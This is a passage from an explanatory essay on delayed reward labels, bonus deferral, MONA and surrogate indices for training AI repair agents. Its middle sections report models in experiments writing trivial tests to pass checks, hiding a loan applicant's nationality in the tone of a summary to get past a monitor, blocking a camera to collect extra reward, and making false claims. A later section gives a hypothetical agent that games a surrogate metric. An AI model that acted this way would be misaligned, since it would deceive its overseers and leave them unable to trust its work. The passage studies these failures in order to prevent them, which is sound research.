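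100 / I(t), where I(t) = 1 − P(t)/D(t)

Hoffmann and colleagues call I(t) informativeness. On day 7 it is slightly negative here, because the patch is more likely than the durable fix to have no report by then, so no bonus for seven days without a report would get the contractor to make the durable fix. Informativeness rises to 0.15 by day 30 and 0.41 by day 90, and approaches 0.56. Waiting therefore lets the employer offer a smaller bonus, because the bonus goes less often to contractors who made a patch.

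Waiting costs the employer money because the contractor discounts future money faster than the employer does. If their discount rates differ by δ per day, the employer's cost is 100 × exp(δt) / I(t). The table gives the average cost per durable fix.

| Payment date | Equally patient | Contractor discounts 0.1% a day faster | Contractor discounts 1% a day faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | $661 | $682 | $893 |
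| Day 70 | $287 | $308 | $579 |
| Day 183 | $191 | $229 | $1,190 |
| Day 365 | $180 | $260 | $6,944 |

The employer should wait until informativeness is growing by no more per day, in percentage terms, than the difference in discount rates, which measures impatience. That is about day 183 when the difference is 0.1% a day and about day 70 when it is 1%.

A single payment date is enough if the contractor has no better offer elsewhere. If the contractor does have one, the employer has to pay a certain amount whatever happens, and it tries to get enough information with as little waiting as possible. Two dates can then be cheaper than one. Suppose a quick test on day 1 gives an informativeness of 0.1, an audit on day 90 raises it to 0.5, and the employer needs an average of 0.3. With a single date, the employer would have to defer all the pay to day 90, because informativeness stays at 0.1 until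 then. Paying half the value on day 1 and half on day 90 gives the required average with half the waiting cost.

Every payment plan has an average informativeness and an average waiting cost. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the cheapest plan for a given informativeness always pays on a single date or splits the payments between two. With two dates, the early payment serves mainly to get the worker to take the job, and the late one provides most of the incentive to do it well. Hoffmann and colleagues show that for a risk-averse worker the employer should spread payments over more dates, and require better performance for the same payment as time passes.

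The theory also assumes that the worker can affect the signals only through the original choice, and its recommendations can be bad when that is false. Durable fixes that fail tend to fail quickly, so a failure on the first day is about four times as likely after a durable fix as after a patch. Taken literally, the model implies paying the bonus for an immediate failure, which the contractor could easily cause.

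### Rules that force employers to wait

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators made banks pay some bonuses later. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, report that the United Kingdom requires banks to defer the variable pay of important risk-takers for three to seven years. Banks can also reclaim it for seven to ten years if performance turns out very poor.

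In one model of bankers' pay, deferring pay for a moderate time reliably reduces risk-taking only if the bankers have good job offers elsewhere, and deferring it for a very long time always increases risk-taking. The shareholders want the risk because they expect the government to rescue the bank if it fails. When a rule restricts one part of a banker's pay, the shareholders can adjust the salary or the size of the bonus to compensate.

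A developer who wants accurate labels doesn't have this conflict. It could arise if a regulator or customer required 90-day labels from a developer who benefits from early ones, as a company paid per resolved conversation might. The developer could follow the rule but change another part of the reward to encourage the same behaviour that early labels would.

### What corresponds to impatience in training?

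An AI agent in training doesn't need money sooner. Reinforcement learning often gives less weight to rewards that come later in a task, using a discount factor that the developer chooses. The developer can still apply a day-90 label to the original repair at full weight.

Waiting hurts the developer instead, because labels become less useful with age. According to daily.dev, a news service for programmers, Cursor releases a new version of Composer every five hours so that each version trains mostly on its own behaviour. If Cursor waited 90 days for each label, it would train on the actions of an agent 432 versions old. Customers' software would have changed too, and some of the old mistakes might no longer matter.

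The contractor calculation still applies if informativeness is a fair measure of a label's value. If a label loses 1% of its value each day, the best time to score a repair is about day 70, and if it loses 0.1% a day, about day 183. This is only an analogy, because the model assumes an impatient worker and nobody seems to have measured how fast such labels lose their value. But it suggests that developers who update their agents constantly will be tempted to use short windows, even if they know some faults take months to appear.

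### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach to waiting. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen an action because of rewards that arrive many steps later. MONA strengthens each action only according to

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The overseer can be a person or an AI model, and can take as long as it likes, but must not use what actually happened after the action. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, provided that the overseer can see why a plan is good.

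Under MONA, later reports don't affect the reward, so the agent gains nothing by delaying them. Farquhar and colleagues show this with the incentive test from *Agent Incentives*. An agent may have an incentive to control every later state and reward under ordinary training, but under MONA it has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

In one of the three settings where MONA was tested, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the task. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on high-quality tests that the model hadn't seen.

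In another, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to lend. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to secretly convey nationality through the summary's tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

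The last setting is a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and earn reward for both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original experiment's published data. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

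MONA's protection weakens if the overseer bases its approval on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to hide the nationality, because this improved the copy's decisions. Similarly, a developer who kept retraining the overseer on complaints about the agent's repairs could let those complaints influence the reward again.

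### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it.

The experiments show little about how much performance MONA would lose in practice, because Farquhar and colleagues designed them so that the highest-scoring strategies were cheating. In a real task, some of the strategies that MONA fails to learn would be good. The researchers also instructed the model to write incorrect code at the start of the programming task, to leave room for improvement during training.

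A weak overseer can reduce performance further. Heath replaced the grid's perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run with this overseer, the agent never cheated but did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate mainly to short training runs, which had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The result doesn't show how well a learned overseer would work with full training.

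### When is foresight better than waiting?

The best time to label an action depends mostly on whether someone can judge it more accurately than by relying on the early reports. Based on the reports at day 7, the patch has a 93% success rate, but only 40% of patches last. An experienced programmer who read the code might estimate the rate at anywhere from 20% to 70%, and would still rank the patch below the durable fix, which succeeds 90% of the time. For this choice, even a rough forecast on day 0 is better than a week of accurate complaint records. But the programmer might be no better than the agent at foreseeing the invoice that broke the billing repair, and in that case only waiting would help.

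Foresight is a poor substitute when the overseer depends on the agent for information. The shopping assistants in *RLHS* learned to make false claims for this reason, and MONA would not have prevented it, because a false claim takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step ones, which need at least two steps. Making a patch takes one step, so MONA discourages it only if the overseer recognises it as a patch. Making a patch and later persuading the customer not to complain takes two steps, and under MONA the agent has no reason to make the patch for the sake of the later reward.

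Waiting is therefore better when the agent has little influence over the reports and most failures are discovered soon enough to be useful. MONA is better when the agent can interfere with reports over many steps, or when failures may never be discovered. It is also safer when even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They instead advised developers to look for reward hacking and correct it. They expected this to stop working as agents got better at avoiding detection, and agents have since become much more capable.

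### Using early signs to predict slow outcomes

A developer who can't wait for an outcome can try to predict it from earlier measurements, known as surrogates. Cancer researchers, for example, may use tumour size as a surrogate for death. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines many such measurements into one prediction, using older data in which the final outcome is known.

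They applied the method to a job-training programme in California. Their 2019 version reports that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The estimate was also more precise than one based on the full nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions the method depends on. Unconfoundedness means that, among people in the experiment with the same recorded background, who received the treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this. Surrogacy means that once the early measurements are known, knowing which treatment someone received doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. Comparability means that the early measurements predict the outcome as well in the new data as in the old.

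In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts, including staff from 15 online platforms, on how often early results mislead. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

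The exceptions often involved the quality of what users saw. Facebook stopped filtering clickbait and similar posts for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had passed the comparison group's after three months. In both cases, the content attracted people at first but later disappointed them, as a patch might do to a customer.

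### Spotify's impatient bandits

Spotify recommends podcasts partly according to how many days a listener returns to a show in the 60 days after discovering it, so it can't measure this for a new show until two months after the first listeners discover that show. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that updates its prediction every day. The method learns from older shows how listening on each day relates to listening on later days, then uses the days observed so far to estimate a new show's total and the remaining uncertainty.

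Zhang and colleagues compared several learners in a simulation based on real listening records for 200 shows. One learner used only whether people returned on the second day, and it kept recommending worse shows however long it ran. Another waited for the full 60 days of data and lost a lot in the meantime. The daily method did almost as well as an imaginary learner that saw all 60 days immediately, but when it started without knowledge of older shows, it did no better than the learner that waited.

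Spotify then ran a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, listening over 60 days per recommendation shown rose by more than 50% compared with a system that waited for full results. For all shows, listening time rose by more than 10%, although users discovered slightly fewer new podcasts. The gain for new shows was large partly because the old system had little information about them and gave each one a standard score.

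### How an agent could game the early signs

None of these results shows that a surrogate stays reliable when an agent is trying to raise it. The 95% agreement at Netflix comes from product changes that people proposed for ordinary reasons. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the highest early score is more likely to find the exceptions.

Suppose a developer has records of old repairs by human programmers. Of the repairs that included a new automated test, 90% had no reported failure within 90 days, compared with 60% of the others. The developer uses these rates as a surrogate to predict whether the agent's repairs will succeed, and rewards the agent based on the prediction. The agent learns to add a trivial test to every repair. The surrogate predicts that 90% of the repairs will reach day 90 without a reported failure, but only 53% do.

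Two of the method's assumptions have failed. Surrogacy fails because, even among repairs with a test, the outcome still depends on whether the repair is durable or a patch. Comparability fails because tests were a sign of careful work when human programmers wrote the repairs, but are not when the agent does. Adding more early measurements would help only if some of them were hard to improve without improving the repair.

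Spotify's method offers some protection against gaming, because actual results replace the prediction as the days pass. A podcast maker who released a burst of short episodes in the first week might get more recommendations at first, but would lose them if listeners stopped coming back. A repair agent that learns from the first week's predictions gets no such correction unless the developer also trains it on the later results.

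Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking a surrogate. A developer who was already reviewing a random share of jobs at day 90 could use those reviews to check the surrogate. About 50 reviews would distinguish a true rate of 53% from a predicted 90%, but the first would arrive three months after the agent started adding trivial tests.
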